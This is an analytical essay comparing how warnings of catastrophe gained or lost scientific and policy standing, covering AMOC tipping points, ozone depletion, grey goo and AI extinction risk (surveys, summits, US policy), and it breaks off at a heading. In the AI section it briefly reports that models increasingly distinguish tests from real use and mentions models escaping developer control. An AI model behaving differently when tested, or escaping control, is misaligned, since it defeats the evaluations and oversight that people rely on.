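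Defenders of the phrase can answer that an uncertain threshold is still worth warning about, and that people would need "unknown-likelihood, high-impact outcome" explained to them. Manjana Milkoreit, a sociologist who contributed to the 2025 report, told ScienceAlert that talking about these risks is "emotionally challenging" but that people should not turn away from them. The two camps overlap somewhat, since she had also criticised the overuse of "tipping point" for social change.

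### Do scientists understate the worst?

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues made the opposite complaint. They argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", because their profession values restraint and distrusts emotion. Scientists may look foolish if they predict a disaster that doesn't come, but if they underestimate a real one, many others will have made the same mistake. One of their examples was sea level, which rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, compared with an IPCC best estimate of less than 2. In 2007 the IPCC's main projections also excluded possible future acceleration in ice flow, because models could not yet calculate it.

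These examples show that the IPCC has underestimated some changes, but a general bias is harder to establish. Its first report, in 1990, projected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions continued to grow, and the world warmed by roughly 0.2°C per decade over the next thirty years. The heavy use of RCP8.5 also seems to err toward more dramatic outcomes. A fair test would count every projection that can now be checked, including the unremarkable ones.

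Michael Oppenheimer co-wrote both the 2013 paper and the 2025 critique by Kopp's group. Someone can think, without contradiction, that scientists are too timid about melting ice and that "tipping point" is a poor name for the danger.

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues, including Lenton, called catastrophic climate change "dangerously underexplored". They asked for research on how warming might lead to societal collapse or even human extinction, and for an IPCC special report. Their programme began with famine, extreme weather, war and disease, which they called the "four horsemen" of the endgame, after the riders in the Book of Revelation. This is unusually apocalyptic language for a scientific journal, but they used it to ask for studies and did not claim that the end was near.

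Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that scientists should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic risks, and that climate research already relied too much on extreme scenarios. Kemp and colleagues answered that the risks were still neglected. Both could be right, because even many studies of crops under RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, would reveal little about whether governments would survive a run of bad harvests. Nuclear winter research has a similar gap, since models can simulate the cooling from soot much better than the political effects of hunger.

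### New evidence and new doubts in 2026

The best direct measurements of the AMOC began only in 2004. They show a decline of about 1.9 million cubic metres per second over twenty years, from an average of about 17 million, but this could still be natural variation. In *The balance of evidence indicates a slowing AMOC*, Rahmstorf and Caesar (2026) therefore combined these measurements with many indirect signs, including a patch of the North Atlantic that has cooled while most of the ocean warmed. They concluded that a slowdown is "very likely" in the IPCC's sense.

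They illustrated their reasoning with Bayes' theorem, using a hypothetical sceptic who starts with a 50 per cent probability that the AMOC has slowed. The cold patch would have a 75 per cent chance of appearing if the AMOC had slowed and a 33 per cent chance if it had not, so seeing it raises the sceptic's probability to 69 per cent. An unusual build-up of salt in the South Atlantic, for which the corresponding chances are 80 and 20 per cent, raises the sceptic's probability to just over 90 per cent.

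The second step assumes that the two signs are independent. If they partly share a cause, the salt might be only twice as likely with a slowdown as without one, rather than four times as likely. The result would then be 82 per cent, which is no longer "very likely". Rahmstorf and Caesar admit that independence is hard to establish, but they have many more than two signs. A slowdown is also different from a collapse, and they say that the location of any threshold remains uncertain.

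van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, question whether a fixed temperature threshold exists at all. When carbon dioxide in their model rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, the AMOC survived 5.5°C of warming. When it rose by 2.5 parts per million, close to the present rate, the AMOC collapsed at about 2°C. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026) quotes Dijkstra's explanation that under fast warming "the ocean simply can't keep up".

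The comparison between fast and slow warming is convincing because nothing else differed between the simulations. The 2°C figure is less certain. The researchers had added a large flow of fresh water to correct a bias that they believe makes the model's AMOC too stable. When they added less, the AMOC recovered in a moderate-emissions scenario where it had collapsed with the larger flow.

Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks asked whether recent models have the opposite fault and make the AMOC too unstable, but they did not claim that the models probably do. Drijfhout had led the 2025 study that found the shutdowns, so he was looking for errors in his own alarming result. He and Sanchez-Franks noted that measurements show no statistically significant decline in the AMOC and that some models respond too strongly to greenhouse gases, and they proposed tests for each step of the collapse.

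Rahmstorf is less hesitant in public. *Collapse of a Key Ocean Current System Could Be Locked In* (Drugmand, 2026) quotes him as saying that a shutdown "is not a low likelihood event anymore". That goes beyond his paper with Caesar, which estimates the probability of a slowdown but not of a shutdown.

### What have governments done differently?

Ordinary projections of warming already give governments reasons to cut emissions, so it is hard to tell how much tipping points have influenced policy. *Remotely sensing potential climate change tipping points across scales* says the wish to avoid them informed the 2015 Paris Agreement. But according to *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, international climate policy did not recognise the need to understand and minimise tipping risks until 2022, so any influence on the Paris negotiators was probably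 indirect. Kopp and colleagues think the Paris targets rested mainly on evidence of economic harm and the needs of vulnerable countries.

The effect on research is easier to see. The British agency ARIA has funded 27 projects on forecasting tipping points, and the European Union supports several more. The Icelandic Met Office says that a 2024 open letter from climate scientists partly prompted a Nordic report on the AMOC that called for better monitoring and preparation. *AMOC Storylines to inform Ireland's National Climate Projections* (Todt, Hanley and colleagues, 2026) describes work to include an AMOC collapse in Ireland's official projections.

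Iceland has gone furthest. *Iceland sees security risk, existential threat in Atlantic Ocean current’s possible collapse* (Withers and Jacobsen, 2025) reported that the country had named a possible AMOC collapse a national security concern and an existential threat. In October 2026, officials from across its government practised their response in the fourth of a series of exercises. The tipping-point claim clearly made a difference here, because a collapse could make Iceland much colder, and a government that planned only for gradual warming would prepare for the wrong climate.

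Few countries have followed. *Iceland Is War-Gaming an Ocean Current Collapse* (Phelan, 2026) cites a study by Jim Hall and Brenden Jongman which found that only two of 91 national adaptation plans, Brazil's and Ireland's, mention the AMOC. Ireland's plan suggests that adaptation alone may not be enough.

For *Gaming Overshoot* (2026), Laybourn, Cox and colleagues ran similar exercises with security experts, policymakers and aid workers. Participants found many measures that would be useful whether or not the AMOC collapsed, but struggled to think of any large enough to prevent a collapse. It was also unclear which institution, if any, was responsible for a danger of this size.

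## What separated the warnings that gained standing from those that lost it?

Governments treat warnings of nuclear winter, asteroid impacts and climate tipping points very differently. NASA has an office for asteroid impacts. Iceland rehearses for a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, which most national adaptation plans don't mention. No American agency runs the nuclear winter research programme that the National Academies recommended.

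Eight features might explain why some warnings gained standing and others lost it. It may help if someone has already observed the hazard, if other people can measure an important quantity, and if independent or sceptical groups get the same result. An official body that assesses the danger and a routine for withdrawing false alarms may also help. Governments have less reason to resist if the remedy costs little compared with the threat and no organised group would lose much by it. Scientists may seem more trustworthy if they keep their findings separate from their policy demands.

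In the table, a "yes" always counts in the warning's favour. High policy standing means a permanent programme with a budget, medium means scattered funding or plans, and low means occasional reviews.

| | Nuclear winter | Asteroid impacts | Tipping points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has observed the hazard | No | Yes | Partly |
| Others can measure a key quantity | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Independent or sceptical groups agree | Partly | Yes | Partly |
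| An official body assesses it | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Scientists can withdraw false alarms | No | Yes | Partly |
| The remedy is cheap relative to the threat | No | Yes | Partly |
| No organised opponents have much to lose | No | Yes | No |
| The finding is separate from policy demands | No | Partly | Partly |
| Scientific standing | Medium | High | High |
| Policy standing | Low | High | Medium |

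These scores are judgements, and several could reasonably be a step higher or lower. Nuclear winter gets "partly" for measurement because scientists can track smoke from forest fires but have no modern city fire of the right kind to measure. Tipping points have high scientific standing as a subject, but scientists disagree about where the thresholds are.

Asteroid warnings score well on almost every feature in the table, so the table can't show which one mattered. The order of events is a little more informative. Astronomers adopted the Torino scale in 1999, after NASA had promised Congress a search, and NASA made planetary defence a formal responsibility only in 2016. A good warning procedure and an official body may therefore be results of standing as much as causes of it. Two other warnings, about the ozone layer and self-replicating machines, can be used to test the list.

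### Ozone depletion before anyone saw a hole

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They are so unreactive that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In late 1973 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. Two reactions would follow:

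Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In one reaction, a chlorine atom destroys a molecule of ozone, and a second reaction frees the atom to destroy another. A single atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules this way. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. When Rowland's wife asked him how the work was going, he answered, "Good, but it might be the end of the world," according to *F. Sherwood Rowland* (Finlayson-Pitts, Blake and Ravishankara, 2022).

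Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their CFC calculation in *Nature* in June 1974, and few people noticed. That September they called for a complete ban on releasing CFCs, at a press conference that the UN Environment Programme describes as unprecedented. They tied their finding to a policy demand as closely as Carl Sagan did nine years later, but unlike Sagan, they published the paper first.

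Industry responded with ridicule. EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster* quotes a 1975 advertisement from the chemical company DuPont: "Before a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence, more facts are needed." DuPont's chairman reportedly called the theory "a science fiction tale", and the inventor of the aerosol valve complained to Rowland's university, according to History of Information. The trade journal *Aerosol Age* speculated that Rowland belonged to the KGB.

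Some scientists also disapproved. James Lovelock, whose measurements of CFCs in the air had prompted Rowland's interest, objected to the pair's "missionary" zeal and asked for a "bit of British caution", according to New Statesman (2012). Finlayson-Pitts and colleagues write that invitations for Rowland to give seminars stopped for almost a decade.

DuPont's request for more facts was reasonable, and some of the new facts favoured industry. In 1976 defenders of CFCs suggested that nitrogen compounds might lock up the chlorine. Rowland took the idea seriously and announced that his estimates of ozone loss had been 20 to 30 per cent too high, which would reduce a predicted loss of 10 per cent to 7 or 8. New Statesman criticises him for announcing this before checking it, and says the announcement delayed a ban. It may have, but it was also evidence that he would change his numbers when given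 a reason.

The National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone in 1976, and in 1977 Congress allowed regulators to act against any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to endanger health through its effect on the stratosphere. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, before anyone had detected a loss of ozone that they could attribute to CFCs. Spray cans were also the easiest use to give up, since many consumers had already stopped buying them.

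### The Antarctic hole and the Montreal Protocol

An international agreement took nearly another decade, mainly because European governments were protecting their chemical companies. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that his team once came across an official European Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. His testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005), is a participant's account that favors his own side.

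In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result seemed too fantastic. American and Japanese satellites had passed over the same region, but, according to Benedick, their software had rejected readings that low as errors. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs and related chemicals.

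Finlayson-Pitts and colleagues write that broad regulation had to wait for evidence of the ozone hole, but Benedick stresses that negotiators acted on an unproven theory. He says that most scientists still thought the hole was an anomaly and that thirty years of measurements had found no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. Both accounts can be right if the hole frightened governments before anyone could explain it. But the hole cannot explain the Vienna Convention, an earlier agreement to cooperate on research, which governments signed two months before the British paper on the hole appeared.

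Scientists announced much stronger evidence against CFCs about two weeks after the Montreal signing, and an international panel confirmed it in March 1988. The explanation involved chlorine nitrate, the compound behind Rowland's downward revision in 1976. On cloud surfaces in the very cold Antarctic winter, chlorine from this compound quickly returns to forms that destroy ozone. Governments later extended the protocol from 8 chemicals to more than 90. *How UCI saved the ozone layer* (Wilson and Vasich, 2023) reported that in January 2023 a UN-backed panel expected the ozone layer to recover within four decades.

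In September 1986, before the treaty, a coalition of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs changed sides and accepted international controls. Benedick attributes this to their respect for the growing scientific consensus. They also had a commercial reason, since they had lost the aerosol market at home and their European rivals had not.

He also says that environmental groups in the 1980s "generally avoided invoking apocalypse", and that he told his own delegation never to exaggerate. He contrasts them with climate campaigners, who in his view became alarmist after the hot summer of 1988 and provoked a reaction from industry. The advice is sensible, but the comparison can't show how much tone mattered, because the industries also differed. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could hope to sell the substitutes, while fossil fuels supplied most of the world's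 energy.

### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines small enough to build things molecule by molecule. He thought they would bring enormous benefits, but warned that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" posed basic threats to life on Earth. Replicators would be dangerous because their numbers could keep doubling. If one machine copied itself in 1,000 seconds and every copy did the same, there would be 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, after ten hours, provided they didn't run out of material or energy. People called the imagined result "grey goo". The software engineer Bill Joy spread the fear more widely in a 2000 essay, and Michael Crichton used it in his novel *Prey* two years later.

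The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who campaigned for public spending on nanotechnology. In 2001 he argued that assemblers, machines that would build things atom by atom, were physically impossible. He said they would need many tiny "fingers" to control each reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to release the atoms.

The two men argued in four letters, printed in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said that enzymes and ribosomes, which build molecules in living cells, work without them, and that an assembler would likewise only have to bring reactive molecules together in the right position. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make silicon or steel, so Drexler needed a new chemistry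 that worked without water. Drexler said he had described one, in which conveyors and positioning devices would replace the random motion of molecules in a liquid. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions that would work reliably must be "very, very short".

The dispute depended on how long that list was, which only experiments could settle, and neither man had done them. Smalley closed by describing a visit to a Texas school district, where nearly half of the 30 best pupils' essays assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. The New Atlantis, which was sympathetic to Drexler, noted that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him in a dozen years. But Drexler was the one claiming that the machines could work, so he needed more than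 the lack of a refutation.

Smalley also worried about funding. Drexler quoted him as saying that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology. Drexler thought Smalley's worry was misplaced, because Drexler had always argued that the dangers made vigorous American research essential. Drexler asked for an independent scientific review.

British scientists were already conducting a study of nanotechnology. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported that many participants at a workshop for the study thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published the full report in July 2004. It put such machines too far in the future to concern regulators and directed attention to the possible toxicity of nanoparticles, which companies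 were already making.

Drexler had retreated from part of the warning a month earlier. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) announced a paper in which he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. They still thought runaway replicators were physically possible. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler explained that simpler machines would do the job better, so nobody would have an incentive to do the difficult work of building a replicator. That is a good reason not to expect an accident, but it is less reassuring about someone who wants to cause harm.

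### Which conditions survive?

Ozone appears twice in the next table because its standing changed so much between 1975 and the signing of the treaty.

| | Ozone, 1975 | Ozone, September 1987 | Grey goo, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has observed the hazard | No | Partly | No |
| Others can measure a key quantity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent or sceptical groups agree | Partly | Yes | No |
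| An official body assesses it | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Scientists can withdraw false alarms | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| The remedy is cheap relative to the threat | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| No organised opponents have much to lose | No | Partly | No |
| The finding is separate from policy demands | No | Partly | Partly |
| Scientific standing | Medium | High | Low |
| Policy standing | Low | High | Low |

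Measurement and independent agreement are the best-supported explanations for why some warnings gained scientific standing and others lost it. Lovelock had measured CFCs in the air before Rowland began studying them, and a London laboratory had measured the rates of the chlorine reactions, so other chemists could check the theory piece by piece. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had also independently proposed that chlorine could destroy ozone. The grey goo warning had no comparable support, because nobody had built even a crude assembler to test.

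Observed harm helps a warning gain standing, but it is not necessary. The United States banned CFC aerosols in 1978, seven years before the Antarctic ozone hole was reported. Waiting for visible harm can also be dangerous. Someone who judged the danger in 1978 by the ozone already lost would have seen no reason to worry. Chlorine over Antarctica tripled from its natural level without any visible effect on ozone, which then collapsed after the concentration passed about two parts per billion.

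Rowland's case counts against a strict rule that scientists should keep their findings separate from policy. He asked for a ban within months of publishing, but his hypothesis still won the Academy's support two years later. His own reputation suffered more than the hypothesis did. A weaker rule may hold, that scientists should publish the evidence before they campaign on it and should avoid making the policy depend on an uncertain number. Sagan's policy argument depended on such a number, his warhead threshold.

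Official assessment can raise or lower a claim's standing. The British review discredited the grey goo warning. For ozone, about 150 scientists from several countries spent more than a year on a study published in 1986, which gave hostile governments a common set of facts. NOAA, the American agency that studies the atmosphere and oceans, lists eleven international ozone assessments between 1985 and 2022. In 1987 Benedick recommended a similar body for climate. Some officials who disliked environmental regulation supported him because they expected such a body to give governments more control over the science, and environmental groups feared that it would. The IPCC began the following year, and governments have mostly not gained that control.

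A procedure for withdrawing false alarms seems to protect a warning's existing standing. Astronomers could raise the estimated odds of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth and then drop them to almost nothing without embarrassment. But warnings don't seem to need such a procedure to gain standing, since none existed for asteroids when Congress first became interested in them, or for ozone in 1978.

The cost of acting on a warning and the opposition to it explain its standing with policymakers, but not its standing among scientists. Fossil fuel companies have much to lose from climate policy, yet climate scientists can study tipping points without having to defend the subject to their colleagues. Avoiding grey goo would have required little sacrifice, since nobody needed the machines, but governments had no reason to make even a small one for a danger that most experts did not believe in. The European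 Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* repeats a conclusion from the agency's earlier studies of neglected hazards that a lack of political will in the face of conflicting costs and benefits seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. The agency had mostly chosen cases in which governments failed to act, so it could not tell how often good information is enough to make them act.

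### Ridicule without a motive

The influence of a label is easiest to see when neither weak evidence nor a threatened interest can explain why people dismissed a warning, and the asteroid warnings come closest to such a case. By 1990 scientists had good estimates of how often large objects hit the Earth, and no industry would suffer if NASA looked for them. Astronomers were still laughed at and rejected, though people at NASA may also have worried about competition for research money.

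Rowland's lost invitations are harder to interpret. He kept losing them after the Academy had supported his work, so the state of the evidence doesn't explain them well. But hosts may have disliked his campaigning, or depended on chemical companies for money, without believing he was a KGB agent. Grey goo is harder still to interpret, because Smalley's talk of monsters came with serious chemical objections and an open concern about funding. In the nuclear winter debate, the harshest remarks about scientific integrity came after better models had already reduced the predicted cooling.

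Ridicule can also hurt those who dismiss a warning. Late in the ozone negotiations, treaty opponents in the Reagan administration suggested that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. According to Benedick, the resulting mockery in Congress and the press helped lead Reagan to reaffirm his support for strong controls.

In both the asteroid and the ozone cases, ridicule probably delayed scientists by years and lost them invitations and space in journals, but each claim still gained acceptance once enough people had checked it.

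### Five cases and eight conditions

With so few cases, some of these patterns could be luck. Suppose that a condition has nothing to do with standing and is equally likely to be present or absent in each case. It would match the outcomes of three cases perfectly one time in eight. Among eight unrelated conditions, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is:

1 − (7/8)⁸ ≈ 66 per cent

With five cases the chance falls to about 22 per cent, which is still high. The conditions are also related. Once people can measure a hazard, independent groups can agree about it, an official body has something to assess, and scientists can tell when an alarm was false. Because these conditions usually occur together, a small set of cases cannot show the separate effect of each.

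Hindsight affects the scores too. Benedick recalls that opponents of the Montreal Protocol called substitutes for CFCs nonexistent or too costly. After the signing, companies found them sooner and more cheaply than anyone had predicted, and AT&T replaced one solvent with a cleaner derived from citrus fruit. Today ozone would score "yes" for a cheap remedy, but an honest observer in 1987 could have given it "partly" at most. The editors of the 2001 European study knew of this problem and asked contributors to judge past decisions by the spirit of the times, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. That is hard to do once the outcome is known, and anyone who scores AI on the same list will have the opposite difficulty of not knowing it.

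A bigger sample would help, but people disagree about which warnings belong in it. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They agreed with the critics on only four: the 1976 swine flu campaign in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn disease. They classed 28 as real dangers, including ozone depletion, which a book had listed among exaggerated fears in 1994, seven years after the Montreal Protocol.

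Hansen and Tickner's result is a good reason to distrust lists of failed warnings, but it doesn't show that false alarms are rare. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and scientists were highly confident that the danger was absent. The supposed link between the measles vaccine and autism did not count, because nobody had restricted the vaccine. Grey goo would not have counted either. They acknowledged that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they found few similarities among the four false alarms they accepted.

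The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes hazards for which authorities ignored even "loud and late" warnings. Historians can study those cases because the harm left survivors. They could never study the most important cases, correct warnings of extinction that people ignored, because no one would be left to do so, a selection effect called the anthropic shadow. The historical record therefore can't show how often dismissed warnings of extinction would have proved correct.

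## How have scientists and governments treated warnings of AI catastrophe since 2023?

Before 2020, technical papers on AI rarely mentioned human extinction. Governments quickly took up warnings of AI catastrophe in 2023, but the United States turned against them in 2025. Many American politicians returned to them in September 2026, after a junior researcher resigned. By late 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked the American government to help develop ways to slow their own work, and Britain's prime minister was promoting an agreement to keep people in control of AI.

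### Safety research that left out extinction

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed AI's threat to human existence at length. They compared their agenda with five earlier ones on AI safety, including one about superintelligence and one that Dario Amodei had co-written. Researchers were already studying how to make AI systems do what people want, but they seldom wrote that failure might kill everyone.

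Critch and Krueger suggested several reasons why academics rarely discussed the risk of human extinction from AI. Computer scientists seldom wrote about the harm their work might do. Most research that might help prevent extinction would also help with smaller problems, which were easier to explain. The idea of extinction from AI had also become popular as science fiction, and they thought sensational media coverage put some academics off.

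The last reason is some evidence that ridicule kept scientists away from the subject, but Critch and Krueger were giving their own impression and had not surveyed anyone. Even without ridicule, a researcher explaining a safety method would probably have chosen a self-driving car as an example over the end of humanity.

### One sentence in 2023

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the Future of Life Institute published its call for a six-month pause. In May, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

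The Center explained that people could find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might help. A professor who warns of extinction on their own may look eccentric, and signing alongside two Turing Award winners reduces that risk. The statement also gives no probability, date, cause or remedy, so people who disagree about all of these could sign it.

These features helped the statement raise the claim's standing but made it poor evidence for the claim. The signatures showed that some of the most eminent people in the field took the danger seriously, but they couldn't show how common that view was.

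### What AI researchers say when someone asks

In October 2023, AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, ran what was then the largest survey on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals. Each respondent received one of three questions about the probability of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

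| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because some people gave very high numbers. The answers are also inconsistent. The median for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances of any kind, which includes loss of control and so must be at least as likely. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording seems to have mattered a great deal.

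Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He complained that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. A separate question about the long-run effects of such machines does require that assumption, but the three questions in the table do not.

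Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and this objection is harder to answer. The survey didn't ask them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace agrees that the forecasts are probably unreliable, but argues that they are still useful because they disprove what people had often claimed, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

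Her conclusion holds even if every researcher who didn't take part in the survey thought the danger negligible. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and only 15 per cent took part. On the question about long-run effects, 38 per cent of respondents, or about 1,000 people, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Those 1,000 are only 5 per cent of the researchers contacted, but they are still far too many to dismiss as a small sect.

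The true share is probably much higher than 5 per cent. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and AI Impacts paid people to take part. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very intelligent machines gave the same median answer, 5 per cent, as everyone else. But Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose researchers might have answered differently.

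A survey from University College London seems to show something quite different. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024 to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use came first with about 11 per cent, followed by misuse and misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues criticised AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future.

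The results are compatible, because a researcher may think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction some day and still worry most about fake videos that are already spreading. Some of those who named malicious use may also have been thinking of engineered pandemics. The London survey shows that few researchers consider extinction their main concern, which is a good reason not to present it as the field's chief worry, but the survey provides little evidence of how probable they think extinction is.

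The London sample is also less representative than its size suggests. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they used came from 4.3 per cent of the 99,516 people they invited.

Support among AI researchers for slowing AI development may have grown since 2023. When AI Impacts asked that year what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic about the future, about 35 per cent chose a slower one. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so opinion could have changed less than the numbers did.

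*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The models learned from human writing, so their answers aren't independent evidence about the danger, but the study suggests that the question has become ordinary.

### A field with its own institutions

Warnings of AI catastrophe gained part of their scientific standing from organisation and money. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, describes how people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk built a research community by recruiting newcomers through web forums and career advice, making forecasts, publishing research and offering cash prizes for ideas. Members of the community then took jobs in technology companies, universities and policy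 organisations, where they could spread its views.

This helps explain why the subject grew quickly, and why critics suspect that its researchers agree partly because of who got hired. But other fields also grow through grants, journals and jobs. Asteroid researchers used military telescopes, and foundations paid for many of the recent studies of nuclear winter. Funding can create a field whether or not its subject is real, so a field's credibility depends on whether outsiders can check its results.

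*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review by outsiders, examined 81 peer-reviewed papers focused on AI and existential risk, selected from 233 records found in two large academic databases in September 2024. It concluded that many of the papers made bold claims without substantiating them, described AI as if it were human, and ignored the companies and infrastructure AI depends on.

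This is a fair criticism of the papers Bareis and colleagues read, but their search terms included "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". The search could easily have missed an experiment in which a model deceives its users, because experimenters often describe what a model did without mentioning extinction, as Critch and Krueger had noticed. The databases also leave out the web forums where much of the field's thinking first appears. Bareis and colleagues therefore assessed the most speculative part of the work on AI risk, and their findings apply less well to the experiments.

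Forecasters have tried to make the claim more precise. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance of catastrophes that would kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population. Their estimates are still personal judgements, but they all refer to the same event. If AI's abilities advance rapidly, the experts attributed about two-thirds of this century's risk of a global catastrophe to AI. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting.

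### Summits and safety reports

Governments responded to the warnings faster than academic researchers did. In November 2023 Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", by accident or on purpose. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test models. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to say in advance which risks they would consider intolerable.

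The countries at Bletchley also asked Bengio to lead an assessment of the science, somewhat like the IPCC's assessments of climate science. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts. It found that experts disagreed widely about loss of control. Some thought it implausible, some likely, and others unlikely but serious enough to need attention.

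The second full report, in February 2026, found that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a large-scale loss of control but were improving in relevant ways. For example, models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which makes tests less informative.

Neither report recommends policies, and governments don't have to approve them line by line, as they do the IPCC's summaries. This leaves the scientists free to write what they think, but it also makes the findings easier for governments to ignore. The United States backed the first report but not the second.

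### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month his vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The organisers had dropped "safety" from the event's name and called it the AI Action Summit. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and the United States removed "safety" from its own institute's name in June. The 2026 summit in New Delhi was called the AI Impact Summit.

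In August 2025 David Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His reason was that the doomers had expected one company's model to improve itself rapidly and leave all the others behind, but the leading models were performing about equally well.

That was a reasonable argument against one scenario. It is less relevant to misuse, which becomes easier if many companies have powerful models, and it does not rule out several companies losing control of similar systems at about the same time. It was also early to call any forecast of superintelligence wrong, since most forecasters had given later dates.

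The American reversal was also incomplete. The renamed institute continued to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Warnings about loss of control lost most of their influence on policy, but warnings about misuse kept much of theirs, because officials who laughed at the idea of machines taking over could still worry about terrorists.

Other governments continued to include both dangers in their rules. In July 2025 the European Union's code of practice for the most powerful AI models listed loss of control among the risks that developers should assess. In September California passed a law that requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, including those in which a model escapes its developer's control. Neither measure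 assumes that extinction is likely, and an official who thinks an accident that kills 50 people is plausible has enough reason to ask for a safety plan.

By June 2026 the US government was intervening again. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Then the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) described the result as licensing in practice. A government can take such strong measures out of concern for national security without accepting that AI might end humanity.

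### The July letter and the September resignation

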